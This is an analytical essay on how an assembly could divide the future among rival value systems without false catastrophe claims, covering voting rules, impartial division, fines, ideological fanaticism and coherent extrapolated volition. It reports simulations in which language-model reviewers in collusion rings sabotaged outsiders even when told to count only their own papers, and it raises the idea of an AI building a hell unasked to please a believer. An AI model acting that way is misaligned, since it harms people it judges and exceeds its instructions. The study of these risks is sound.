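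Suppose B has records proving how dangerous it is, everyone knows it has them, and its danger is equally likely to be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If B always kept quiet, the assembly would assume the average, 0.5, so B would open its records if its danger were 0 or 0.25. Silence would then suggest one of the other three values, which average 0.75, so B would also open its records at 0.5. That would raise the estimate for a silent B to 0.875, so B would open them at 0.75 too. B would therefore stay silent only at 1, and the assembly could infer that value from its silence.

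This works only if the assembly knows that the records exist. Suppose there is an even chance that B has no records, whatever its real danger. A silent B might then be harmless but have no way to show it, and the assembly's estimate after silence would be about 0.61. A B that has records and whose real danger is 0.75 or 1 does better by staying silent. The assembly could reduce this problem by requiring every group to keep records from the start, before anyone knows which groups the records will count against.

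Two opposed claimants can reveal the truth between them even if the assembly doesn't know what evidence exists. Suppose A and B both have the complete file on B. A will produce every page that makes B look dangerous, and B every page that makes it look safe. If A quotes one alarming paragraph from 10,000 pages, B can supply the page on which its leaders rejected it. Neither side has to be honest or fair, and the assembly only has to read what they bring. If the rivals had only stories, the assembly would be no better informed after hearing them.

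Disclosure by rivals works only if each side can get the evidence that helps it. A can't quote secret plans it has never seen, and B can't quote a favourable report that only A's spies have read. The rivals must also have opposing interests in every page of the file. If a page shows that A and B once planned to attack C together, neither will produce it. The method therefore assumes that rivals don't collude, and the assembly would do well to let C search the file too.

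### What voting can and cannot do

An assembly that can't get reliable evidence might let the groups vote. A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule must either always pick one fixed voter's favourite or always choose between the same two options. Other rules can be strategy-proof only if something restricts what voters' preferences can be.

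A majority vote on whether to include or exclude B has only two options, so nobody can gain by voting against their own preference. This doesn't help B much, because A wants B's share and so honestly votes for exclusion. A no longer needs to invent a catastrophe, since the rule doesn't require voters to give a reason. Adding a third option, such as a smaller share for B, would again give voters an opportunity to gain by misreporting their preferences.

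The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 how to avoid the theorem's conclusion when preferences have a single peak. Preferences have a single peak when the options lie along a line and each voter has a favourite point, liking options less the further they lie from it on either side. Suppose five groups are deciding what percentage of its requested share B should get, and their favourite answers are 0, 20, 40, 50 and 60.

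If the assembly takes the average, B gets 34 percent, and the group that favours 20 can lower this to 30 by claiming to favour 0. B gets 40 percent if the assembly takes the median instead, and the same false claim has no effect. The group could move the median only by naming a figure above 40, which would push the result further from what it wants. Exaggeration also gains nothing under the weighted median over moral theories.

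Moulin's method also lets the designer add fixed ballots that no voter casts. Two such ballots at 60 would raise the median from 40 to 50. An assembly that considered wrongful exclusion worse than wrongful inclusion could use fixed ballots to favor inclusion, provided it added them before it knew whose share was in question.

Preferences about B may not have a single peak. A group might most like to exclude B, accept a B with a full share and a peace treaty, and most fear a small, resentful B with weapons, so its two favourite options would lie at opposite ends of the range of possible shares. Where preferences do have a single peak, the median also prevents any alliance from misreporting in a way that benefits all its members. But it assumes a fixed list of voters, so A could still gain by splitting into three groups with a ballot each. And if three of the five groups honestly want B to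 get nothing because they would divide its share, the median is zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues study the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's choices between pairs of outputs. They show that a single dishonest rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. With $k$ raters, a fully strategy-proof method can reduce the average benefit to $1/k$ of the best achievable. Their compromise, the "pessimistic median", estimates each rater's values, takes the median separately for each feature, and chooses the behaviour with the best worst case given the possible errors in the estimates. This resembles maximin, but the range of errors depends on which comparisons the raters receive, not on how they answer, so a rater can't widen it by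 exaggerating a danger. When the features can vary independently, a rater's possible gain from lying shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. This guarantee doesn't cover raters who coordinate their lies.

### Dividing a dollar impartially

Another approach is to let A judge B but prevent A's judgment from increasing A's own share. *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008) develops such rules for partners dividing a profit, among other cases. Each participant reports only what the others deserve relative to one another. A participant's report must not affect their own share, and if all the reports fit a single division, the rule must choose it.

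For three participants, exactly one rule meets both requirements. Write $(C/A)_B$ for what C deserves relative to A in B's opinion. A's share is then

$$x_A=\frac{1}{1+(C/A)_B+(B/A)_C}$$

and the other two shares follow the same pattern. A's opinion doesn't appear in the formula for A's share.

Suppose A thinks B deserves twice as much as C, B thinks A deserves three times as much as C, and C thinks A deserves one and a half times as much as B. These opinions are consistent, and A gets $1/(1+\tfrac13+\tfrac23)=\tfrac12$, B gets a third and C gets a sixth. The table compares these shares with the results if A alone turns against B, and if A and C do so together.

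| Reports | A | B | C | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three honest | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| A says C deserves ten times as much as B | 50% | 8% | 24% | 18% |
| A says the same, and C says A deserves ten times as much as B | 70% | 5% | 24% | 1% |

In the second row, A's attack reduces B's share by three quarters, but A gains nothing. Part of B's loss goes to C and the rest is not paid to anyone, because this rule distributes the whole dollar only when the reports agree.

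With four or more participants, de Clippel and colleagues can avoid the waste. They split the dollar into equal parts and assign one to each participant. The other participants divide that part by an impartial rule that may leave something over. The person it is assigned to has no say in the division and receives whatever is left. When enough participants judge each pair, the rule can also use the median of their opinions. With six participants, three people judge each pair within a part, so one extreme opinion can't determine the result.

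These rules give people a reason to be honest only if they care about nothing but their own share. Business partners dividing a profit may come close to that, but people with rival value systems have views about how everyone should live, including the people in other groups' galaxies.

Suppose A counts each percentage point that B receives as a loss of a tenth of a point of its own. When everyone is honest, the outcome is worth $50-3.3=46.7$ to A. After the attack on B, it is worth $50-0.8=49.2$. A prefers the second outcome, even though its own share doesn't grow and 18 percent goes to waste. A much weaker dislike would have the same effect, because attacking B doesn't reduce A's share. Even without spite, A has a moral reason to misreport what B deserves if it sincerely believes that C would use the resources better.

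In the basic model, no one is fully excluded, because every report must give each of the others something. The model can be extended, with some qualifications, to reports that recommend nothing for someone. In either case, reports would be harmless to B only if the judges didn't care what B does with its share, and such judges may be as hard to find as judges who don't want that share for themselves.

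The third row shows a simpler weakness. A and C don't change their own shares, but each raises the other's, so both gain at B's expense. Impartial division therefore assumes that participants don't trade favours. If the assembly published the reports, A and C could easily keep such a bargain, because each could check that the other had done its part. Secret reports would make these bargains riskier, but they would also hide unfair judgments from B.

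A designer who doesn't know how greedy or hostile the participants are could still compare rules by how badly each might perform. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2004) proposes choosing the rule with the smallest maximum regret across all the preferences that participants might have. Minimax regret is safer here than in the dispute over B, as long as the designer fixes the list of possible preferences in advance and the rivals can't add to it.

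### Fines for false alarms

If the assembly can't remove A's motive to exaggerate, it could try to outweigh that motive with a fine for false alarms. But it can fine A only if someone finds out that the alarm was false.

Stelmakh and colleagues also designed a statistical test for manipulation that limits false accusations to 5 percent. In the first four rounds of their game, the test detected the manipulators in 57 to 100 percent of trials when it could use the true ranking of the players. With only the participants' own rankings, it detected them in at most 17 percent. An assembly has no true ranking of value systems by danger, so it would have to use the weaker version of the test.

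It might wait and see how B behaves, but only if B gets a share. Suppose A gains 10 units if B is excluded, its false alarm succeeds with probability $p$, and it pays a fine $F$ if the assembly includes B and B turns out to be harmless. A's expected gain is

$$10p-F(1-p)$$

At $p=0.5$, any fine above 10 deters A. At $p=0.9$ the fine has to exceed 90, and at $p=0.99$ it has to exceed 990. If the alarm is certain to succeed, no fine deters A, because A will never have to pay it. A is fined only for alarms that the assembly ignores, and those have done B no harm.

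A fine for every alarm that doesn't come true would also silence honest people, because someone who correctly warns of a one-in-ten chance of disaster will see no disaster nine times out of ten. The assembly could instead ask for a probability and base the fine on the square of the error. If A believes the chance is 10 percent, it then expects to pay $0.09F$ if it says so and $0.73F$ if it says 90 percent. Unlike a penalty for lying, this would make even a sincere exaggerator think harder. But it still requires someone to observe what B does.

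The assembly could sometimes test A's claim by including one in every 20 accused groups, chosen at random. If the alarm otherwise always succeeded, a fine above 190 would then deter A. But if B really would cause a loss of 1,000, a one-in-20 chance of including it means an expected loss of 50, which is more than the 30 units lost by wrongly excluding a good neighbour.

Fines work much better for claims about the present, which inspectors can check whether or not the assembly excludes B. The assembly could therefore fine A for false statements of fact and give its forecasts little weight. It would also have to watch for alliances in which the poorest member makes all the accusations, since a group with no assets can't pay a fine.

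### What alliances change

Alliances also increase the gain from sabotage. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates scientific conferences in which reviewers compete with the authors they judge. If a reviewer gets a rival's paper rejected, its place probably goes to a paper other than the reviewer's own. If the reviewer belongs to a ring of $k$ members who look after one another, the ring is $k$ times as likely to benefit as the reviewer would be alone, while the risk of getting caught stays the same. Similarly, if the assembly divided B's share equally among ten other groups, A would receive a tenth of it alone, but a bloc of four would receive four tenths from the same accusation.

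In some of the simulations, AI language models played the reviewers. Under one set of rules, ring members based on a DeepSeek model sabotaged outsiders in 75 percent of the cases where they could, compared with 12 percent for reviewers outside the rings. When Li and colleagues removed the extra incentive by telling ring members to count only their own papers, the members still sabotaged outsiders 39 percent of the time. Simple numerical agents with the same goal showed no such effect, so belonging to a ring seems to have made the language models more hostile than their interests required. If the groups in an assembly behaved this way, removing the incentive to accuse rivals would prevent only some of the accusations.

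Choosing judges at random can keep allies off the panel, but only if there are many judges to choose from. In a simulated pool of 10,000 reviewers, a ring of 20 got 0.243 percent of its papers accepted through collusion when the conference assigned reviewers at random. When reviewers could ask for particular papers and the conference granted 30 percent of allies' requests, the ring got 71 percent accepted this way. An assembly should therefore not let groups volunteer to judge B.

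Suppose the contest draws four judges for B at random from the other groups, which include A and its two allies. If there are 1,000 groups in all, the chance that at least one of those three will judge B is about 1.2 percent. If there are only ten, it is 88 percent.

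## Fanatical ideologies: a current warning put to the test

A's accusations against B have so far been invented, but a real warning of the same kind appeared in February 2026. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues (2026) argue that fanatics could use advanced AI to cause astronomical suffering, and that anyone designing institutions for the long-term future should take care not to give them power. Althaus and colleagues don't ask for anybody's share of the future, and they give many reasons to doubt parts of their own case, so nothing suggests strategic catastrophizing. But sincere people can be wrong, and an insincere rival could use the same argument against B. The warning should therefore face the same tests as any other catastrophe claim.

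### Certainty, hatred and violence

Althaus and colleagues identify ideological fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. It is unrelated to Pascalian fanaticism, which is a property of decision rules.

Each mark is a matter of degree, and the authors think people with high levels of all three are the most dangerous. A Nazi who lacked certainty could still change his mind. Someone without hatred has no motive for mass harm, and someone who hates but won't use violence does little damage. Strong moral conviction alone doesn't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King held radical views for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, looked for allies across racial lines and opposed violence.

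### Eight of the ten worst atrocities

The historical part of the case is based on a list of the ten deadliest intentional mass killings since 1800. Althaus and colleagues judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of them. These include the killings under Stalin, Mao and Hitler, and the Taiping Rebellion in China, in which a self-proclaimed messiah's followers fought a holy war that killed over twenty million people. They attribute the other two, King Leopold's Congo and the First World War, mainly to greed and to competition between great powers, respectively. The ten events account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths in all 116 atrocities that killed more than 100,000 people. Among events with more than 500,000 deaths, they attribute 69 percent of the deaths to fanatical actors and 16 percent to non-fanatical ones.

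They add that they aren't historians, that many of these classifications are uncertain, and that no atrocity has a single cause. They count the Second World War as three entries. Adjusting for world population would probably bring in the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the eight to seven. They leave out famines they consider unintended, which removes about 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward and 25 to 30 million in British India, but they include the famine in Soviet Ukraine because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed over 15 million people, but mostly before 1800. Even so, if the Second World War counts as one event, it and three other atrocities with clear fanatical involvement still account for more than 100 million deaths, so the main finding would probably hold under most changes to the list.

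The finding is harder to apply to a group that hasn't killed anybody. The list shows how often the worst atrocities involved fanatics, but an assembly judging B needs to know how often fanatical groups commit such atrocities. If there have been 100 fanatical movements since 1800 and eight of them caused one of these atrocities, the rate is 8 percent. If there have been 4,000, it is 0.2 percent, which is below the break-even credence of about one in 200 for a loss of 1,000. We can't calculate the rate from the list alone, because it leaves out the fanatical movements that caused no such atrocity.

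The argument might also seem circular, since willingness to use violence is one of the marks and everyone now knows who went on to kill. The authors answer this well for the best-known cases, where an observer could have seen the marks in time. Hitler displayed all three in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, almost a decade before he took power, and Lenin called for a "desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906.

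### Who would create a hell

Above all, Althaus and colleagues fear that fanatics would want their enemies to suffer forever. To find out how common such wishes are, they surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept 1,084 for analysis. Participants had to pass two attention checks, say they had answered honestly and give a valid age. The survey also asked what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and what share deserves unbearable pain forever, and the researchers dropped anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110 percent.

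Participants rated three statements about eternal punishment on a seven-point scale. Because many people contradicted themselves, the authors used a combined measure. It counts only people who agreed with a statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves such pain forever.

| Statement | US, UK, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
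|---|---|---|
| If hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people forever | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

The authors put much more alarming figures in a footnote, though someone trying to frighten readers would have led with them. Between 51 and 57 percent of participants in China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey agreed with the statement about hell on its own, compared with 18 to 20 percent in the US and UK. In Pakistan, the share fell from 51 percent to 25 percent when the authors also required the answer "forever", and to 10.5 percent when they required all three answers.

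The limits they state are serious. The questions were abstract and hypothetical, and people answer such questions unreliably. The samples came from online survey platforms and did not represent their countries. Some participants may have clicked through quickly to earn more per hour, and translation may have changed what the questions meant. The authors suspect that many people read the statement about hell as asking only whether they disliked evil people. In Pakistan, 13 percent of participants met the inclusion criteria. A stricter selection of 748 people gave similar but somewhat less punitive answers.

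The survey also gives little support for singling out a particular religion. The authors worry more about the religious route to a man-made hell, but China, where most people are atheist or agnostic, is in the higher group. Pakistan is in the lower one, though its data are the least reliable. Agreement with the statement about hell correlated at 0.25 with sadism and at 0.26 to 0.37 with several questions about fanaticism. These correlations are too weak for anyone to tell from a person's ideology whether they would want a hell.

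### From a wish to a machine

Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has proposed that people should build a hell, and most theologians would probably call the idea blasphemous. But they can imagine believers misreading scripture as a prophecy that they must fulfil themselves. The jihadist group ISIS spent resources trying to hold Dabiq, a town of no strategic importance, because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle. Althaus and colleagues also suggest that an AI too eager to please a believer might build heaven and hell without being asked, to match the believer's expectations. Non-believers have similar impulses. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens one of his books with a fantasy of torturing Hitler, though he is adamant that he would never act on it.

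In the past, a fanatic needed control of a state to do harm on a large scale, but one who controlled a superintelligent AI that did whatever its user intended might not. The AI could detect and crush opposition, and the fanatic might live indefinitely, so the regime could become permanent. The fanatic also wouldn't have to conquer everyone else. The authors think that if defence turns out to be easier than attack, fanatics might keep 1 percent of the reachable universe forever, which could be enough for astronomical suffering.

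The step from survey answers to action is the weakest part of this argument, because most people who say that the wicked deserve endless pain will presumably never torture anybody. The authors reply that a powerful enough AI could make acting on a wish as easy as answering a survey, because people would only have to tell it what they want. They compare this to the bombing of Hiroshima, whose pilots probably could not have killed the city's civilians by hand.

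That is plausible, but the size of the risk still depends on whose wishes the AI carries out and how many of those people mean what they say. Suppose 300 people chosen at random control the most powerful AI systems, and 12 percent of them would give the combined answer about hell. If one in 10,000 people who give that answer would act on it, there is about a one in 280 chance that the 300 include such a person. If one in 100 would, the chance is about 30 percent. The survey can't show which rate is closer to the truth.

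But people who gain power are not a random sample. The authors note that the leaders of fanatical movements have almost always had traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, and that most fanatics who gained power did so through coups or revolutions. This is a better reason for concern than the survey, and it calls for checking the people who might control AI rather than whole populations. The AI might also refuse a fanatic's orders. The authors recommend training AI systems to be compassionate and not to help with coups, which would prevent the feared outcome even if a fanatic were in charge.

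### Why reflection may not help

Some people hope that humanity will reflect together on its values before making any irreversible choices. Including everyone seems fair, and a wider range of views makes it more likely that somebody will find the right one. Even if only a few people do, they might achieve most of what they want through moral trade.

Althaus and colleagues doubt that these arguments extend to fanatics. People who are certain they already have the truth want to lock it in and silence dissent, so including them could make the right view harder to find. Moral trade requires at least partly compatible aims. Someone who values only bliss and someone who values mainly wisdom could agree on a society with both, but no arrangement would satisfy both Nazis and Jews. Fanatics may also see any compromise as betrayal, and some forbid so much that few possible futures would satisfy them.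 Althaus and colleagues give the example of a strict Islamic study group in Saudi Arabia in the 1990s that banned even *The Smurfs*.

This is a good reason not to let fanatics veto or dictate the result, but a weaker reason to keep them out of the discussion. The authors themselves say that a framework could include many voices and still limit which outcomes are allowed. They also cite evidence that around a fifth of people in Western societies don't think their beliefs should depend on evidence. Admitting only people committed to seeking the truth would therefore exclude many people from the assembly who don't hate anyone.

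### How the warning does on the earlier tests

Shue's test for acting on an unmeasured danger requires a mechanism that people understand and signs that its conditions are accumulating. The warning meets the first requirement only for part of the mechanism. We understand well enough from history how fanatics with power come to commit mass cruelty, but nobody has seen a fanatic use AI to build a hell, and the warning presents the religious routes only as conceivable.

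Some of the conditions are developing, but others are not. AI is advancing quickly, and Althaus and colleagues cite measures of democracy that have declined since about 2004. Forecasters on the website Metaculus raised the probability that several powers will share control of transformative AI from 67 percent in August 2025 to 74 percent in January 2026, and such a world leaves more room for a fanatical minority. But Althaus and colleagues find that only three authoritarian states, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, are clearly under fanatical rule. Together they have about 2 percent of the world's population and 0.5 percent of its economic output. Althaus and colleagues think it almost impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up in AI, and they expect fanaticism to lose in the end, partly because it makes enemies of potential allies and drives away scientists. The most important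 condition is that a fanatic controls the strongest AI, which would therefore probably require theft or a coup in one of the leading countries.

The warning does better on Rawls's requirement that evidence be of a kind everyone can accept. Critics can check death tolls and survey data without deciding which religion is true, and almost everyone recognises endless torture as a harm. But Rawls would also want the harm to be reasonably certain or imminent, and the authors concede that any specific scenario is unlikely.

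The evidence is about fanaticism in general, so someone who used the warning against a particular group would face the same difficulty as the Europeans with their cancer studies in the beef dispute. The authors estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people could count as ideological fanatics, but they base this mostly on surveys that are 10 to 20 years old and stress that the number depends heavily on where one draws the line. To exclude B, A would have to show what B's own leaders say, plan and do.

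### A word that both sides use

The reversal test asks whether the accused could make the same charge with equally good support. When the charge is only the word "fanatic", they nearly always could. *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (Katsafanas, 2019) gives examples from five centuries. Martin Luther used the word against his religious opponents, and rival branches of Christianity later used it against one another. Kant called Taoists fanatics and was later called one by Nietzsche. In 1816 the British abolitionist William Wilberforce answered the charge by writing that if it was fanatical to feel the sufferings of his fellow creatures, he was an incurable fanatic. In 1836 John C. Calhoun told the US Senate that abolitionists were waging "a war of religious and political fanaticism", and abolitionists said much the same about the defenders of slavery.

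Katsafanas still thinks the word can have a neutral meaning. Enlightenment philosophers such as Locke and Kant saw a fanatic as someone who is unwaveringly committed to an ideal, refuses to expose it to rational criticism, and believes it has some authority beyond reason. Katsafanas objects that this could describe a peaceful and tolerant believer such as Pope Francis.

According to Katsafanas, fanatics hold a value sacred, meaning that they won't weigh it against anything else, and they need to hold it sacred to keep their sense of self intact. They also feel that the value is threatened when other people don't accept it, and they identify with a group that shares it. The Amish, by contrast, have sacred values but don't seem to mind that most Americans live differently. The account doesn't depend on what the value is, although Katsafanas thinks that some values, such as freedom from coercion,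 are hard to hold fanatically. He claims that people with all four traits are disposed to violence, not that they will commit it.

Groups need a separate definition of fanaticism. In *Group Fanaticism and Narratives of Ressentiment*, Katsafanas argues that a fanatical group must have features that promote fanaticism in its members. He rejects violence as the criterion, because Britain used violence against the Nazis and Nelson Mandela co-founded an armed organisation. He also rejects extremism, because people judge what is extreme by the standards of their time. In the American South of the 1960s, the Freedom Riders counted as extremists for challenging racial segregation. A group may not be fanatical even if all its members are. If some neo-Nazis start a knitting club and talk only about knitting, the club is harmless. To prove its case, A would therefore have to show that B makes people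 fanatical, not just count the fanatics in B.

People can apply a neutral definition unfairly, and outsiders can't easily see whether someone's sense of self depends on a sacred value. The clearest case Katsafanas describes is a nineteenth-century farmer in Massachusetts who killed his small daughter because he believed God required it. He was calm and reasoned quite well. He had predicted that she would rise from the dead on the third day, and when she didn't, he explained that a "day" in scripture has no fixed length. An interviewer who never asked about his revelations might have noticed nothing wrong. The marks Althaus and his co-authors use are somewhat easier to check, especially a willingness to use violence, which leaders often announce. An assembly that relied on them should apply them to A as strictly as to B.

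### Liberal killings and longtermist fanatics

Some readers applied the warning to the people most likely to agree with it. A doctoral student from Indonesia pointed out that between 500,000 and 1 million people died in the country's anti-communist purges of 1965–66, with encouragement and intelligence from Western powers that presented liberal democracy as good for everyone. On this view, danger also comes from confident, respectable outlooks that their holders mistake for plain reason. The authors agreed that the United States bears substantial responsibility, but they blamed a fanatical anti-communism that divided the world into good and evil, and said the liberal states involved had betrayed their own principles.

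Other readers found this too convenient, since communists can likewise say that Stalin betrayed communism. If every atrocity that a liberal state supports counts as fanaticism, no atrocity can count against liberalism. The authors answered that liberal democracies commit such crimes by evading their own safeguards, and that a free press, courts and elections can later expose them, whereas Marxism-Leninism concentrates power by design. The difference is real, and in their data democracies account for less than 3 percent of deaths from mass violence. But the data exclude famines that the authors considered unintended, including those in British India, and one reader noted that the British Empire used classical liberal ideas to justify doing nothing about major famines.

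Another reader warned that longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future, could produce fanatics. A dogmatic person could calculate that a nearly infinite future justifies any means now. The authors agreed, and had already written in a footnote that effective altruism, a movement closely linked to longtermism, might risk becoming fanatical. Their own argument could lead such a person to the same conclusion. If fanatics with 1 percent of the universe could cause astronomical suffering, almost any measure against them might seem justified.

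One commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that fanaticism is the wrong target. The commenter argued that the Mongols killed for conquest without considering their enemies evil, so a cure for fanaticism would have stopped Hitler but not Genghis Khan. The commenter blamed imbalances of power and wanted to spread power more widely. A co-author replied that plain conquerors would have no reason to want eternal suffering and would be more open to trade. An assembly dividing the future could spread power without having to decide who is a fanatic. Excluding B would instead concentrate power by giving B's share to the other groups. But spreading power would do little for anyone B mistreated inside its own territory.

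### Limits that apply to everyone

Althaus and colleagues say they don't want fanatics "utterly disempowered at all cost", because such absolutism would itself risk conflict. They also warn against treating fanatics as irredeemably evil, since many can reform. A group that expects to be excluded whatever it does has little reason to reform, and may decide to fight while it still can.

They suggest that a charter for the future should, above all, forbid anyone from deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. They would probably give fanatics similar protection from acts that fanatics find morally appalling, such as the gratuitous burning of holy books. A would gain nothing under the ban on inflicting suffering by calling B fanatical, because the ban is on an act and applies to A as well. It would also cover people inside B's territory.

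The paper leaves open how anyone would monitor or enforce such a law across galaxies. It also expects that defence may be much easier than attack, which would make enforcement harder, since nobody might be able to stop B once it had settled and armed its territory. The assembly would therefore have to set up inspections, or limits on what B's AI systems can do, before it handed over B's share.

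## Coherent extrapolated volition: a proposal to exclude no one at the start

An assembly that wants laws for everyone, such as a ban on inflicting extreme suffering, must still decide who may help write them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed excluding nobody at that stage when choosing the values of a superintelligent AI. He argued that the AI should work out what all living people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and act where their answers agree. It should not follow the values of its programmers or of any group they approve of.

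### What Fred would want

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this helps Fred by giving him box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would want if he knew the facts. Extrapolating it means predicting how Fred's wishes would change if he knew more, thought faster and were more like the person he wishes he were.

In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI's model of Fred's mind shows that his real reason is hatred, that he thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that without the hatred he would be horrified by his plan. The AI would conclude that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

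The AI would do this for everyone, allowing for how people would influence one another, and act only where the results cohere. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, settled wish of 10 percent of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60 percent. Where people would still disagree, the AI should leave the choice open.

Yudkowsky had several reasons for counting everyone. Programmers have no special moral authority, and a list of principles they wrote into the AI would probably contain mistakes that nobody could later remove. Choosing only wise and kind people would not help, because the programmers would have to decide who qualified. He also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI.

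### Taking away the prize

If the programmers could choose whose values count, everyone else would have a reason to stop them or to build such an AI first. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are careful enough to worry about their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew writing the same kind of AI. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, but they could advise him not to trust his present opinions and to include the whole world, and he would give them the same advice. Bayle's case for toleration also relied on principles that both sides could accept.

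Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later version of the proposal, compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, but both might agree to let the AI work out the mass from the evidence, especially before they knew the answer.

Under this proposal, A gains nothing by telling the AI that B is dangerous. B's people count because they are alive, however frightening their values look. A also can't gain by overstating how strongly it feels, since the AI studies people's minds instead of collecting their reports. When A believes its own exaggerations, the AI works out what A would want if it knew the truth about B.

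A human assembly can't read minds, but it could fix its list of members before anyone argues about their values. It would still have to settle how much weight each member gets. A commenter on Arbital's page notes that a rich person might want to weight people by their current influence, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of AI researchers, investors and regulators, who might then refuse to cooperate. A story about what B might do to the galaxies has little bearing on these disputes, because they are about who counts.

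### Later doubts

Two days after he first wrote the essay, Yudkowsky called it "already obsolete" in the text itself. He had confused a procedure for asking what future people want with a description of a pleasant future, and he no longer thought the procedure had to start with his rules about coherence.

According to Arbital, nobody should try the proposal with their first advanced AI, which should have a much more limited task. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that it probably wasn't a good idea for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt it at all. The principle of starting with everyone doesn't depend on the technology, but there is a separate objection to it.

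### People who want others to suffer

Yudkowsky saw in 2004 that including everyone means including people who want others to suffer. If only 20 percent of people would care about fairness after reflection, the other 80 percent might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, since this would not harm any of the voters. They might also vote to disenfranchise the 20 percent, so a procedure that began by including everyone could end in exclusion. Yudkowsky considered this a real possibility, but thought that programmers who adjusted the procedure to prevent it would be taking over the world themselves.

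*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 essay, argues that such fears are usually exaggerated, because people tend to overestimate how evil their enemies are and because rulers do many cruel things to stay in power that they would have no reason to do once secure. It adds that a tyrant who tortured a few thousand enemies forever would be doing something terrible, but would not ruin most of the future unless he also created vast numbers of new victims. Commenters replied that some people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake, and that a believer's wish for a hell might outlast the belief in God because it had become part of how that person pictures a just world.

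Nobody has observed reflection on this scale, and the survey on eternal punishment recorded only what people say now. Forethought doubts that reflection will lead people to agree. Two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. People may also refuse to follow the advice of their wiser selves.

Even a few cruel people could cause a disaster. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* guesses that about 1 percent of people have more sadism than empathy. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, shows what such a minority could do in a version of the proposal that uses the moral parliament. The delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide the outcome, so a group with 1 percent of the votes bargains as if it had a 1 percent chance of getting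 its way.

Suppose 99 percent of people want a heaven worth 1 to them, and the rest want to put everyone else in a hell worth −100. If the talks fail, the majority can expect

$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times(-100)=-0.01$$

An empty future, worth 0, would be better than that. The 1 percent can therefore demand almost everything in return for giving up hell. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, the majority could expect 0.98, so it would concede very little.

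Under the moral parliament, a group could not gain power by claiming higher stakes, but here a group gains power by sincerely wanting something terrible, without having to exaggerate or bluff. Yudkowsky accepted the criticism and wrote in his 2023 note that such a group could "steal the entire future". A comment on Cederborg's essay adds that governments would be unlikely to agree to a procedure that gives people extra power because they want to hurt others.

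Cederborg's solution is to ignore any preference about a person unless it shows concern for that person's wellbeing or the person approves of counting it. This would also protect B, because A's wish that B get nothing is a preference about B. But Augustine wanted to use force against the Donatists out of concern for their salvation, so his preference might pass the test. The rule also covers only the people the procedure started with, so beings later created to be tortured would need separate protection.

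Arbital describes a different safeguard. The AI first works out what everyone would want, then whether the project's contributors would, on reflection, accept the result. They can only say yes or no, so they can't enlarge their own share. If they say no, the AI starts again without the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore everyone else's wishes if given the power. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down. This brings back some exclusion, but the AI bases it on what it finds in people's minds and applies the same test to A and B. An assembly that copied this procedure would have to rely on accusations again.

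### Forbidding acts instead of groups

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests a charter that would take a middle course, admitting every value system but forbidding certain acts, such as torture. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into his starting procedure because he expected at least three in ten of the rights he chose to be mistakes. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would produce a bill of rights anyway. An assembly can't rely on extrapolation to do that, and a ban on torture is less likely to be a mistake than most rules it could write.

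If A can't exclude B, it may try to get the assembly to forbid what B values. A would gain less this way, since B would keep its share. But suppose the share is worth 10 to B if B can continue its most important practice and 1 if it can't. Once the assembly bans the practice, A may be able to buy the share for a little more than 1. A would therefore still have a reason to exaggerate, though it would have to pay something and B would lose less than under exclusion.

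A ban on acts is easier to check than a claim about a whole value system if the ban targets the harm itself, as a ban on torture does. If A wants to ban B's schools because their pupils might become torturers in a later century, the assembly must again judge a forecast.

Even torture may be hard to recognise. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that people could train digital beings to endorse their situation, whatever it was like. Inspectors could not rely on what such victims told them. They would need some understanding of which systems can suffer, and B might sincerely disagree with them about that.

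### When a majority bans what it does not value

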